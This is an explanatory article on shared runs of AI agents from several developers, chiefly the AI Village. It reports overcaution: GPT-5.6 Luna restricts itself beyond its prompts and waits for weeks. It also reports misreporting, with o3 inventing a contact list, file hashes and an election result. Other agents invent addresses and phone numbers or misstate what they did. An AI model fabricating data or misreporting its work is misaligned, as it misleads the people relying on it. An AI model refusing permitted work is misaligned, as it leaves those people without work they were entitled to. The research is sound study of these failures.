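# Running AI agents from several developers together in one shared environment

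## What a shared run is and what it can be used for

Most tests of an AI system give one model one task and score the result. Since April 2025, a few experiments have instead put several AI agents in one environment and left them to talk, work and affect one another for days or months. The agents run on models from competing developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The best-known experiment is the AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest streams to the public. Emergence World, from the company Emergence AI, followed in 2026. People use these experiments to learn what agents can do, which developer's models behave better, and what happens when models from different developers mix. Each question needs different evidence, and one long run rarely provides all of it.

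### Agents, scaffolds and groups

An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it choose actions, see the results and act again. The model itself only takes in text and images and returns text. In *How the AI Village works*, Adam Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, explains how his organization lets a model use a computer. A server sends the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists the available tools. The model replies with a choice of one tool, such as clicking at certain screen coordinates, typing or sending a message to the group chat. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

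In the Village's first weeks, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, set out to thank donors to the agents' charity appeal. It went to its Gmail tab, drafted the whole email, and then made up an address to send it to. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, a human had to point out that the address was not real and that no amount of debugging would help. Each action was a reasonable response to what was on the screen, but nothing in the loop itself checks whether the overall plan can work.

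The scaffold is the software around the model: its prompt, tools, memory and the loop that executes its actions. Every result from an agent depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold's effect can be large. Binksmith gives the example of the Pokémon video games, for which some developers have written tools that help a model navigate the game world and read the state of the game. Models do much better with these tools, but it is then hard to tell how much of the problem the model solved and how much the programmer did.

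Memory here means text that an agent writes for itself and that the scaffold adds to its prompt in later sessions. Agents need it because a model can work only with what fits into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. Christine Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer. Her *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how repeated summarising keeps a conclusion in these notes but drops the doubts once attached to it, so that a later session starts from "that issue has been resolved" and has no reason to look again.

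A shared run is one continuous run in which several agents act in the same environment and can affect one another. A mixed group contains agents running on models from more than one developer, while the agents in a single-model group all run on the same model. In a solo run, one agent works on the same task alone.

Solo runs help show whether a group's achievements come from collaboration. AI Digest has given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole village. She gives no figures, and a few runs are too few to settle the question. Even if the result holds, it could mean either that working together adds little or that its benefits and drawbacks roughly cancel out.

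### Three questions and the evidence each needs

The easiest question to answer with a shared run is whether a behaviour can happen at all, because a single observation is enough to show that it can. Such an observation, called an existence proof, doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or why. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment" and warns that another run or another environment might have turned out entirely differently.

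A solo run can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it would occur. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it could not find credentials it already had. An unplanned finding in the logs was that the agent invented a phone number when Apple's form required one, although it had asked the researchers for help earlier in the run. The run therefore established that an agent can publish an app almost unaided, and that an agent which sometimes asks for help may at other times quietly make up missing data.

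An agent that can do a task may still fail at it most of the time. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in twenty, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and anyone who hears only about the success cannot tell this agent from one that never fails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers report a success rate over many attempts, or per dollar spent, alongside the best case where feasible. A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but the absence of a behaviour from that run is little evidence that it cannot occur, since a behaviour that arises in one run out of ten will be missing from a single run nine times out of ten.

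A fair comparison between models requires giving the agents the same task, tools and starting memory, and equivalent agents to interact with. It also requires enough runs to show that the gap between two models is larger than the gap between two runs of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues think that open-ended evaluations of this kind don't meet the last requirement. With only a few runs, variation between runs can exceed the differences between agents, so they conclude that the method "cannot cleanly rank models".

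More runs do not help if another factor changes whenever the model changes, because an observer can mistake that factor's effect for the model's. Such a factor is called a confound. Tekofsky points out one in the Village, where each model has a single persistent instance with a single accumulated memory. If that instance behaves strangely in its fourth month, the cause may be the model or what the instance wrote down during the first three months, and watching it for a fifth month will not show which.

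Only a shared run can test whether mixing models changes what each one does. The test requires a mixed group and a single-model group that share a model and have the same number of agents, roles, tools, rules and starting conditions. A solo run is not a sufficient comparison, because if an agent behaves differently in the mixed group, the cause might be the other developers' models or the presence of any other agents, including copies of itself. The single-model group separates these possibilities because its agents interact with each other but not with other models. Both groups also need to be run more than once, since two groups on the same model can behave differently by chance.

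### From Smallville to Emergence World

The early experiments with groups of language-model agents each used a single model, so they could not show what happens when different models are mixed. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in a small simulated town called Smallville for two days of game time. All of them ran on gpt3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT available to the researchers. One agent, Isabella, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café. Agents passed the invitation on to each other, one helped her decorate, and five came at the right time. The researchers had written in only Isabella's plan and another agent's crush on a neighbour.

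Smallville's main contribution was its scaffold. The software recorded everything an agent perceived in a long list and, before each decision, picked out the entries to put into the prompt. It ranked them with a simple sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the entry. Importance was the model's own rating of the event from 1 to 10, and relevance measured how close the entry was in meaning to the current situation. The software rescaled each term to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Park and colleagues then removed parts of the scaffold (memory, reflection and planning) and interviewed the agents to test how believable they remained. Each removal made the agents less believable. Because the study varied the scaffold and held the model fixed, its results support causal conclusions about the scaffold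 but not about differences between models. Runs with mixed groups vary the models instead, so the scaffold should stay as constant as possible.

In 2024, Project Sid, from the company Altera AI, put a larger population of agents into the game Minecraft. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a run of four hours, or twelve days in the game, in which agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion. All the models came from one vendor.

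The AI Village grew out of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, to give a hundred agents a computer each and let each pursue its own goal in public. AI Digest tried this on a smaller scale. Binksmith dates the start to 1 April 2025, and AI Digest's timeline dates the first goal, raising money for a charity, to the next day. The four original agents were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April and xAI's Grok 4 in August. When Kozobarich wrote about the Village a little over a year after its launch, it had 27 agents and ran eight hours a day.

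The Village ended up with a mixture of models because AI Digest wanted to show what the newest systems could do, so it added each leading developer's new model as it came out. The launch post, Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*, suggests some deliberate experiments, such as giving agents conflicting goals or including a secret saboteur, but the organisers never varied the models while keeping everything else fixed. Akkil and colleagues did this in Emergence World. They ran five copies of one simulated town for fifteen days, with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Testing the effect of mixing requires a matched comparison like this, though the published figures come from one representative run per town.

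### The case for testing models in company

Akkil and colleagues make the fullest case for shared runs. Firms that use agents for customer service, research or infrastructure management will run them continuously, alongside other firms' agents that have different models, instructions and incentives. Many deployments, however, rely on tests of the agent alone on a fixed set of tasks. Such tests cannot reveal bad behavior that spreads from one agent to another, or a failure of coordination between two vendors' systems. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely in a mixed population, and that certification should take place in representative mixtures of agents.

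The company that makes this argument also builds the platform for putting it into practice, but people without that interest have come to similar views. Kozobarich observes that the safeguards large AI companies now add to their agents, such as reviews of memory between sessions and delegation to specialist sub-agents, depend to some degree on all the agents in a system sharing a model family. She considers the Village's mixture of models more realistic. In *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz recalls that Google researchers had language models play the donor game, a standard experiment on cooperation. They found that Claude cooperated with itself, while the Gemini and OpenAI models of the day did not. This shows that a model can have traits that appear only among other agents, which tests of lone agents would miss. Because each group contained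 only one model, the result doesn't show what a Claude agent would do among agents that do not cooperate.

The strength of this argument depends on whether agents behave differently in mixed company. If they behaved just as they do alone or among copies of themselves, isolated tests would be enough and mixed runs would be an expensive way to repeat them. Only evidence can settle this, however plausible a future full of interacting agents may be. Testing "representative mixtures" also requires knowing which models a deployed agent will meet, and in what proportions. A town shared by four particular models tests that combination, and adding a fifth model or changing the balance could give a different result.

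Researchers also give up experimental control in an open setting. Kapoor and colleagues, who count the Village among their examples and have Tekofsky as a co-author, describe this as a tradeoff. A benchmark gives every model the same environment, but its tasks are narrower and tidier than real work. They use the term "open-world evaluation" for long, messy tasks in realistic settings that researchers assess by reading the logs closely. These evaluations are more realistic, but the environment is not fixed, so other groups cannot reproduce a run exactly. The internet changes, and a task repeated a year later will not be the same. Cost also limits repetition. Binksmith put the Village's computing and infrastructure bill at about $10,000 a month when some fifteen agents were working four hours a day.

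Conditions can be matched more or less closely. Emergence World gives every town the same tools, rules, starting resources, and schedule of weather and news, but lets the agents use the internet. Its designers note that an experimenter can switch off the live feeds to make conditions more nearly identical.

Recovering control afterwards is harder, as a later run of the Village's first goal shows. On 2 April 2026, AI Digest again asked its agents to choose a charity and raise money for it. It included only the agents in one of its two chat rooms, because the 2025 group had only four agents and a smaller team would make the two attempts "more comparable". But in April 2025 any viewer could help the agents by writing in the chat, which AI Digest had since closed to the public. The new goal message also advised the agents to pick a well-known charity. Any difference between the amounts raised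 would reflect the combined effects of better models, less human help, the new advice and a year of changes in the outside world, and it would be impossible to tell from the totals alone how much each contributed.

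## How the AI Village works

Between the two fundraisers, AI Digest changed the chat and the wording of the goal, doubled the Village's daily hours, brought in new models and restricted whom the agents could contact. Any of these changes can alter what agents do, so it helps to know the set-up before reading about their behaviour.

### One action at a time

Each prompt to an agent contains its memory, a record of recent events, and a description of its situation and tools. According to Binksmith, the recent events are messages from other agents in the group chat, the agent's latest actions on its computer, and the thoughts it wrote down while taking them.

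A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows one turn of the loop of prompt, action and screenshot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had opened a computer session labelled "Send Carpentries email" and sent a thank-you note to The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers. With the sent message on its screen, the agent wrote that its next action would be a single click on a small arrow in the header, to see the recipient's full address. Even a short email takes many prompts when each one produces such a small action.

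Clicking has become less common since then. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that joined in September 2026, chose to study the Village's own logs. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a profile page for that agent, it found that the agents had moved from the graphical interface to the shell, where they type commands and get text back. One command can replace many clicks, so an agent can now do much more with the same number of actions. (Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes the summaries on these profile pages, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.)

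### Memory

To keep recent events from filling the context window, the scaffold encourages the agent to "consolidate" every 40 actions (a click or a chat message counts as one action). The agent writes down what it chooses to keep, the server appends this to the existing memory, and a new session starts with the updated memory. Memory carries over from one goal to the next indefinitely.

When the memory exceeds a maximum length, the agent must shorten it. AI Digest asks agents to keep as much as they can and blocks rewrites that are too short, since an agent could otherwise lose most of what it knew in one step. The agents discovered the threshold on 25 May 2026, when they had a day to improve their memories. *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. The scaffold rejected the rewrite and gave the minimum as 7,500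 characters, or roughly 1,200 English words. This minimum applies only to forced rewrites; Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed an ordinary consolidation with 6,486 characters.

How often an agent consolidates depends on how fast it acts. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 134 computer actions per active hour and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 28, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. If both consolidated after every 40 actions, Luna would start a new session about every 18 minutes and Fable about every 86. Kozobarich worries that summaries may keep a conclusion and drop the doubts, and Luna would run that risk several times as often as Fable in a working day.

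A memory is also only text in a prompt, and nothing forces the agent to act on it. Claude Opus 4.7 had written itself a rule to look for its own earlier messages before posting, but it never did the check and sent another agent the same feedback twice. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicates by requiring a four-field note before each message, though an agent presumably still has to remember to run the script.

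An agent that knows it has forgotten something can search the Village's history. It asks a question about a range of dates, and a second AI answers using the full chat transcript for that period. This doesn't help an agent that doesn't realize it has forgotten something. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again. The search may also return false claims, because it relies on what agents said in the chat. If an agent announced an email that it never sent, a later search could report the email as sent.

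### What one agent can check about another

Each agent has its own memory and its own Linux computer, on which it can install what it likes. AI Digest also gives each one a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agents share the group chat, a GitHub organisation that holds their projects, and any Google documents they choose to. The organisation has an access token for Cloudflare, a web-hosting service, so agents can put websites with databases online. By November 2026 the shared code was on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, according to the memory reproduced in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

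This division determines which claims an agent can test. It can read the code in a shared repository or visit a website that another agent says is finished. It can't open another agent's inbox, and its prompt includes other agents' chat messages but not their screens. If an agent claims to have emailed twenty charities, the others therefore can't verify it unless the sender posts proof. False statements about private actions should be harder for the group to correct than false statements about shared files. Luna's reviews in November show how much easier shared files are to check. Luna checked a batch of ten records for a joint project and found that in all ten, the posts' authors did not match the identifiers cited for them.

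Agents can also keep notes where other agents can, in principle, read them. During the memory day, many agents moved most of their notes to GitHub and kept only a short internal memory pointing to them. They agreed on a common index format so they could find one another's material, and Claude Opus 4.6 built a scanner that eventually found more than 118 items in ten repositories. However, Kozobarich observes that Village agents produce exhaustive records and seldom go back to them.

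Claude Fable 5.1 used some 350,000 events and 2.3 million turns of tool use from the Village's logs to compare what agents said they had done with the commands they had run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rated the same claims without seeing Fable's ratings. Their agreement was about 0.78 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. They found no claims that the logs contradicted, a more favourable result for the agents' honesty than most accounts of the Village. However, both raters are Village agents judging fellow members, and the lack of contradictions in the claims they sampled is little evidence about claims that leave no trace in a command log.

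Agents' access to the Village's public website, which shows what every agent is doing, has varied. In May 2026, the memory of a temporary guest agent, which AI Digest has published, included a note never to open the website. In November, the memory in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* listed a text file on the site as useful.

### Hours, goals and rooms

The Village began with four agents running two hours a day. *My pitch for the AI Village* explains that it had only enough computing power for that. AI Digest's timeline shows the day lengthening to three hours on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. More than 15 agents eventually shared the four-hour schedule. The Village now runs eight hours a day on weekdays, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pacific time, according to the AI Village newsletter. With the 27 agents of mid-2026, that makes 216 agent-hours a day, compared with eight at the start.

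A staff member starts each goal with a chat message, usually on a Monday, and the system prompt repeats the goal so that agents don't lose the details. The first fundraiser lasted 38 days, and the next big project, to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people, took 33, but later goals usually last a week. Agents collaborate on many goals. On others, they work in parallel, as when each built a personal website, or compete, as in a chess tournament. In some weeks, the agents choose their own goals.

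From the summer of 2026, at least some agents also had individual goals, which appear in the prompt below the goal for the whole Village. GPT-5.6 Luna had to build relationships with agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* lists the goal of maximising views on a YouTube channel, and its *Claude Fable 5* lists the goal of maximising profit from a merchandise store. Because such different goals give agents different reasons to talk to one another, a low count of chat messages may reflect the goal as much as the model.

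When the group became too large for one conversation, AI Digest split the chat into two rooms. #best contains the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest contains the other agents. An agent leaves #best when its developer releases a stronger model. AI Digest wants to see how the newest models interact without distraction from weaker ones, and how older and smaller models manage. On 25 May 2026, the members of #best were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6.

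AI Digest has since changed this arrangement. By late summer 2026 it was running a side Village of 11 agents, open to humans, alongside the main one, according to its post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*. The agents' memories from November mention #general, a numbered room, and #deliberation, where only two agents could post.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 jointly led the goal that began on 11 November 2026, which was to take a census of the world's AI agents and map it live. Gemini 4 Carbon could break ties. By 24 November, according to Claude Opus 5's memory, Claude Fable 5.2 was the sole leader, and only five agents, including Astra, were allowed to merge changes into the main version of the shared files. Another rule barred agents from reviewing entries they had found.

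An agent's obedience should be interpreted differently when there are formal leaders. Luna's memory included a rule that all other agents should follow the leaders' coordination, and its session titles for 12 to 14 November were nearly all about waiting for an assignment. In 2025, an agent that went along with another's plan was usually deferring to a peer. Luna was following an explicit rule, so its waiting is poor evidence of how readily it accepts another agent's judgement.

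### How people intervene

The group chat was open to the public until August 2025. Viewers used it to get stuck agents moving again, send them on random errands and sometimes troll them. During the contest to run the most profitable merchandise store, for instance, agents fell for a campaign about surging "squirrel stocks". In August, a person found the working link to an online form after the agents had spent two days failing to share it. Binksmith says the early models were so bad at using a computer that they needed this help to get anywhere. AI Digest closed the chat once newer models could act independently, so that it could be confident a strategy came from the agents. People can still email the agents, but the agents often don't read the messages.

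Staff now send the agents few messages. On the 20-hour weekly schedule, they typically sent one message to start a goal and between one and four more during the week. They step in to pause the Village for repairs or to explain a feature they forgot to describe. When agents stray far from the goal, staff sometimes bring them back and sometimes leave them alone to see how far they will go.

The organisers shape behaviour more than the number of staff messages suggests, because the scaffold also sends automatic nudges to idle agents. Kozobarich attributes the nudges to agents such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept promising progress and then stopped 80 minutes early. Claude Fable 5.1 counted 1,574 nudges in the logs and concluded that they had no lasting effect, but it found that a single edit to the standing prompt raised the use of comments marked with a hash sign from 0 to 78 per cent within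 three days. These are an agent's own analyses of observational data, but such a large jump so soon after an edit is a good reason to check for prompt changes before crediting the agents with a new habit.

The agents' contact with the outside world has changed most. In the Village's first months, they rarely wrote to people unless a goal required it, and those attempts mostly failed. By the autumn of 2025, they could contact people on their own initiative. Even harmless unsolicited messages, such as GPT-5.2's thank-you note to The Carpentries, took someone's time to read. That winter, AI Digest changed the prompts to stop unsolicited messages.

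An agent that wants to contact a real person, or to post on a website meant for people, now has to use a tool called "request outreach approval". The agent names the recipient and supplies the text, and the staff approve the request if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the check because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI agents outside the Village. If the staff deny a request, the scaffold prompts the agent not to go ahead. The agent still has its email account, so the rule seems to depend largely on the agent choosing to comply.

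Some agents follow rules more strictly than they need to. With approval, Luna posted one public message to each of six outside projects and got no reply. It then decided to act only on a new, explicit invitation and waited for weeks, answering automatic nudges with polite explanations of why waiting was correct. AI Digest reports that the GPT-5.6 models as a group impose stricter limits on themselves than their prompts do. Other agents work under the same approval rule, so the model family probably contributes to this behavior, but without AI Digest's rule, Luna might have had no such principle to extend.

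### Who joins, who leaves and who gets different treatment

AI Digest still adds the leading developers' new models as they come out, but at first each new model replaced an existing agent. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April 2025, o3 replaced o1 a day later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May, OpenAI's o4-mini ran for one day before Claude Opus 4 replaced it. The group began to grow on 18 August, when Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined.

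New agents fill in a worksheet alone on their first day, before they meet the others. They predict, among other things, whether they will hold their position or defer to avoid conflict. The answers record only how the model describes itself before the group can influence it.

Agents now rarely leave, because AI Digest wants to see what culture emerges over a long period. They leave when a developer shuts down their model, and in a few cases AI Digest has retired agents that struggled with the scaffold or persistently disrupted the others. The remaining agents are therefore a selected group, and a later fall in disruption could reflect these removals rather than better models.

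In late November 2026 a chart on Claude Fable 5.1's page named 38 agents:

| Developer | Agents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus; Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Haiku 4.5; Fable 5 and 5.1 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5; GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra; GPT-6 Astra, Luna and Sol; GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 4 |
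| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 and K3 | 2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 and 5.3 Flash | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1 |

The chart omits Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which the agents' memories list at the top of the census. Counting them, the Village had about 40 agents. More than two thirds came from Anthropic and OpenAI. There were more than a dozen Claude agents but only one Grok agent, Grok 4.5.

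Binksmith calls the scaffolds "pretty much the same". The tool descriptions are identical, apart from small technical changes for each developer's interface. Gemini agents get two extra instructions, which AI Digest added because these agents kept making the same mistakes. They must use a tool to find an element's exact position on the screen before clicking it, and they can make at most one tool call per response. One agent, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, ran on a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

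DeepSeek-V3.2 differs most from the other agents because it can't process images. AI Digest therefore gives it only a terminal and a script for using Gmail from there. It sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that need a graphical interface. It posted about 21 chat messages an hour by November 2026, twice as many as any other agent. Some of that may be due to its dependence on others, and some to the model. Its restriction is probably less of a handicap than it was at the start, because agents have generally moved from clicking to typing commands.

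### The public record

In 2026 AI Digest released more than a year of Village data to researchers. The *AI Village dataset* listed about 123,000 chat messages, 37,000 computer sessions, 1.14 million turns of computer use with their screenshots, and 165,000 memory entries. AI Digest updates it roughly weekly. Staff review each request for access, and users must agree not to train AI systems on the data without written permission and not to try to identify individuals. AI Digest can report on only a fraction of what happens in the Village, and it has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who analyse the data and write up their findings.

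Researchers can test many of the Village's stories by comparing what an agent claimed in the chat, what it did on its computer at the time, and what it later wrote in its memory. The exact prompts are harder to recover because the Village's code is not public and AI Digest left the raw logs of model calls out of the data, though it may release them to vetted researchers. A researcher who wants to know what an agent could see when it accepted a false claim has to reconstruct the prompt from the chat, the agent's memory and its preceding actions. A dated changelog records edits to prompts, tools, memory and membership, and AI Digest tells users to read it before they draw conclusions about behaviour over time.

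The dataset also includes about 800 summaries by language models. AI Digest advises researchers to treat these as secondary because the models wrote them without seeing inside the computer sessions. It also warns that the agents, especially the older ones, sometimes misread their screens or misreport what happened. Researchers therefore need to check an agent's account of its actions against the screenshots, which the other agents generally could not do in 2025.

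## How a false contact list spread through the AI Village

In June 2025, the four agents then in the Village spent about four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had made up. The other three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the list into their memories and kept searching after people told them it didn't exist. AI Digest has repeatedly used the episode as its main example of error spread, in which one agent's false claim enters other agents' beliefs, documents or memories. It blames the agents' readiness to agree with one another, but other explanations fit the record about as well.

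### Four days in June

The agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. They began on 16 May, and o3 took on the search for a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a budget and started looking for venues to spend it on. In 26 days it sent one email to a venue. It also claimed to have a phone and offered to make the whole team's calls. Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500. On 10 June Binksmith told the agents to give up on venues and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

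To find guests, Sonnet made a sign-up form and began promoting the event on Twitter. Then o3, for no reason that AI Digest could identify, invented a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni slack", a private chat workspace. It told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story, instead of reporting that there was no list.

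All four agents then tried to recover the contents. AI Digest's timeline page for the goal, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, reports that o3 supplied SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so o3 must have made these up too, but to another agent a hash looks like proof that somebody has had the file. Several viewers said in the chat that the list had never existed. On 13 June Binksmith told the agents the same thing, adding that one of them had probably hallucinated it and that all of them had then recorded it in memory.

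The agents spent some of their time trying to rebuild the list. Opus searched its own mailbox and produced a list of the Village's agents and its helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts, while o3 eventually included some local media outlets. After four days the agents gave up and accepted that the original had never existed. On 16 June Opus opened the real sign-up form and found eight genuine replies. Two days later, 23 people came to the park.

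The two accounts differ on when the search began. The recap places it after the choice of Dolores Park. The timeline page, whose narrative Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, puts it a week earlier, on 3 June, but includes Binksmith's message of 13 June in the same entry. The recap's order seems more likely, because the four working days from 10 to 13 June would end with his correction.

Tekofsky says the false contact list took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents worked two hours a day, so eight hours is four full working days, or a sixth of the 48 hours the goal took. If the recap gives events in the right order, the agents also spent part of that time struggling to share a working link to the sign-up form. The figure may therefore be a better measure of how long the false belief lasted than of how much work went into it.

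### How the invention became a fact

AI Digest later proposed an explanation for o3's part. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suggests that o3 fills gaps with placeholder data and, when it later shortens its memory, loses the warning that the data is a placeholder, so the data looks like an ordinary fact.

She tested the first half of this idea in a side Village, where agents with fresh memories had to open a Twitter account. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she recalls that the Claude agents refused on ethical grounds or stopped at a test meant to keep out bots. GPT-5 kept trying. o3 said it couldn't open an account, then made up a handle and password to report instead. When agents with fresh memories had to build a personal website, o3 invented a person called Alex Doe as its subject. Because o3 started these tests with an empty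 memory, it can't have picked up the habit of making things up from months of its own notes.

The evidence that o3 forgot is weaker. Tekofsky looked through the Village's data and found o3 making up data, forgetting that it had done so, and then inventing reasons why the data existed. But she gives no counts, and AI Digest's accounts of the episode do not trace the 93 contacts to a note that marked them as a placeholder. Her explanation is plausible for the contact list mainly because o3 did similar things elsewhere.

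She also says that none of the other agents have this habit, which now looks too strong. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents, including one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by breaking their tools or asking them to download files that weren't available. All of the agents sometimes guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without saying so, and then gave a confident answer. Several fabricated a local file. Sonnet was in a similar situation when o3 sent it to fetch a list that didn't exist, and it also made a file, though an empty one. o3 may have differed from the other agents mainly in how often it invented things that nobody had asked for.

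Sonnet's file gave the claim apparent support. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the episode as a case study, treats the file's creation as the decisive step because the shared file system then carried the belief from agent to agent "with no message ever being sent". This account is incomplete, since o3 told Sonnet to look for the list and the agents argued about it with viewers in the chat. But an agent that opened the file without having seen those messages would have found a specific name and a specific number, and nothing to show that Sonnet had only just created it.

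Memory then made the claim harder to remove. Kozobarich observes that within a session, an agent that notices a mismatch can often check its log of actions. In later sessions it has only its notes, and it can drop the doubts from them as it shortens them. Suppose Sonnet's first note had read "o3 says it has a list of 93 people; I could not find it, so I made an empty file". A shorter version might be "93-person list: file is empty, contents missing", and a still shorter one "recover lost contacts". Each is a fair summary of the one before, but a reader of the third can't tell that the only evidence for the list was o3's word.

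Binksmith's correction suggests that something like this happened. The number stayed the same, but the explanation of where it came from changed. o3 had claimed to have a mailing list, but Binksmith had heard that the agents now believed they had lost responses to their sign-up form. The timeline page gives a third version, in which the agents thought they had compiled a list.

Searching can also produce apparent evidence for a false belief. Kozobarich describes either this incident or a very similar one, in which agents hallucinated a document, spent a day looking for it and took people's corrections for gaslighting. The agents' logs showed only that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real, but they treated the logs as evidence that it existed. In a later history of the Village, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 called the incident a "formative moment", when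 agents chose their collective experience over official statements.

Newer agents still lose track of the evidence of what they have done. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a blog post about the Village by floomf2653, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 messaged three people on 6 August 2026 to ask for money on behalf of Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.5 later saw the messages, it did not remember sending them and wondered whether someone had hacked it. The suspicion was wrong but had some basis, because someone had just broken into Opus 4.6's account.

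Better notes would not prevent every such error. In autumn 2025 the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International declined to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. Tekofsky found both the rejection and Sonnet's claim in Opus's memory. Yet over dozens of emails, Opus came to write that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though it had the rejection in its memory each time.

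### Whether "sycophantic agreement" explains the spread

According to Tekofsky, the false belief spread to every agent through "sycophantic agreement". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it has reason to know better. She gives other examples of agents agreeing too quickly in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. She once sent the Village an instruction while its ten agents were busy with other things, and all ten praised the idea and changed direction. When the agents elected a leader, some voted for DeepSeek-V3.2 because it already had the most votes.

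The label implies a reason why the agents accepted the list, and one episode without a comparison can't establish that reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming on similar grounds. It compares that research to earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and calls for proper control conditions, less reliance on anecdotes and no unwarranted mentalistic language. "Deference" is a safer word here because it doesn't specify a reason. It means accepting another agent's claim or plan without checking it, or against one's own evidence.

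Sycophancy doesn't easily explain some of what the agents did. If they agreed with whoever was speaking, they should have given in when viewers told them the list did not exist, but they held out for days. They had some reason to be cautious, since other visitors to the same chat were asking them to look at cat pictures or follow a "Liberation protocol". The agents didn't accept everything from each other either. When Gemini emailed artwork for the story to all the other agents, they ignored it. AI Digest says it is still exploring why only some information enters the agents' collective memory.

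The other agents did not always side with o3. While the agents were organising the event, viewers urged them to hold an election for leader, a role o3 had taken for itself. Sonnet voted for o3 to stay and Opus voted against. Viewers then encouraged a public vote, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the count. Sonnet checked the count and reported that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

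Sonnet could see the vote count, but the list supposedly belonged to o3, and no other agent could search o3's computer. When a search of the shared files failed, the list could still have been somewhere else. This makes the agents' first reaction more reasonable, but it explains their behavior on the fourth day less well, because by then any of them could have asked o3 to paste ten of the addresses into the chat.

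By then the agents may also have mistaken repetition for confirmation. Once all four had the list in their notes, each could find three others who seemed to know about it, though every mention went back to o3. Kozobarich writes that when several agents in the Village settle on the same interpretation, the agreement "begins to feel like evidence". She reports a similar error from the study *Agents of Chaos*. Two agents relied on the same identity signal, which an attacker might have compromised, and then treated their agreement as an independent check.

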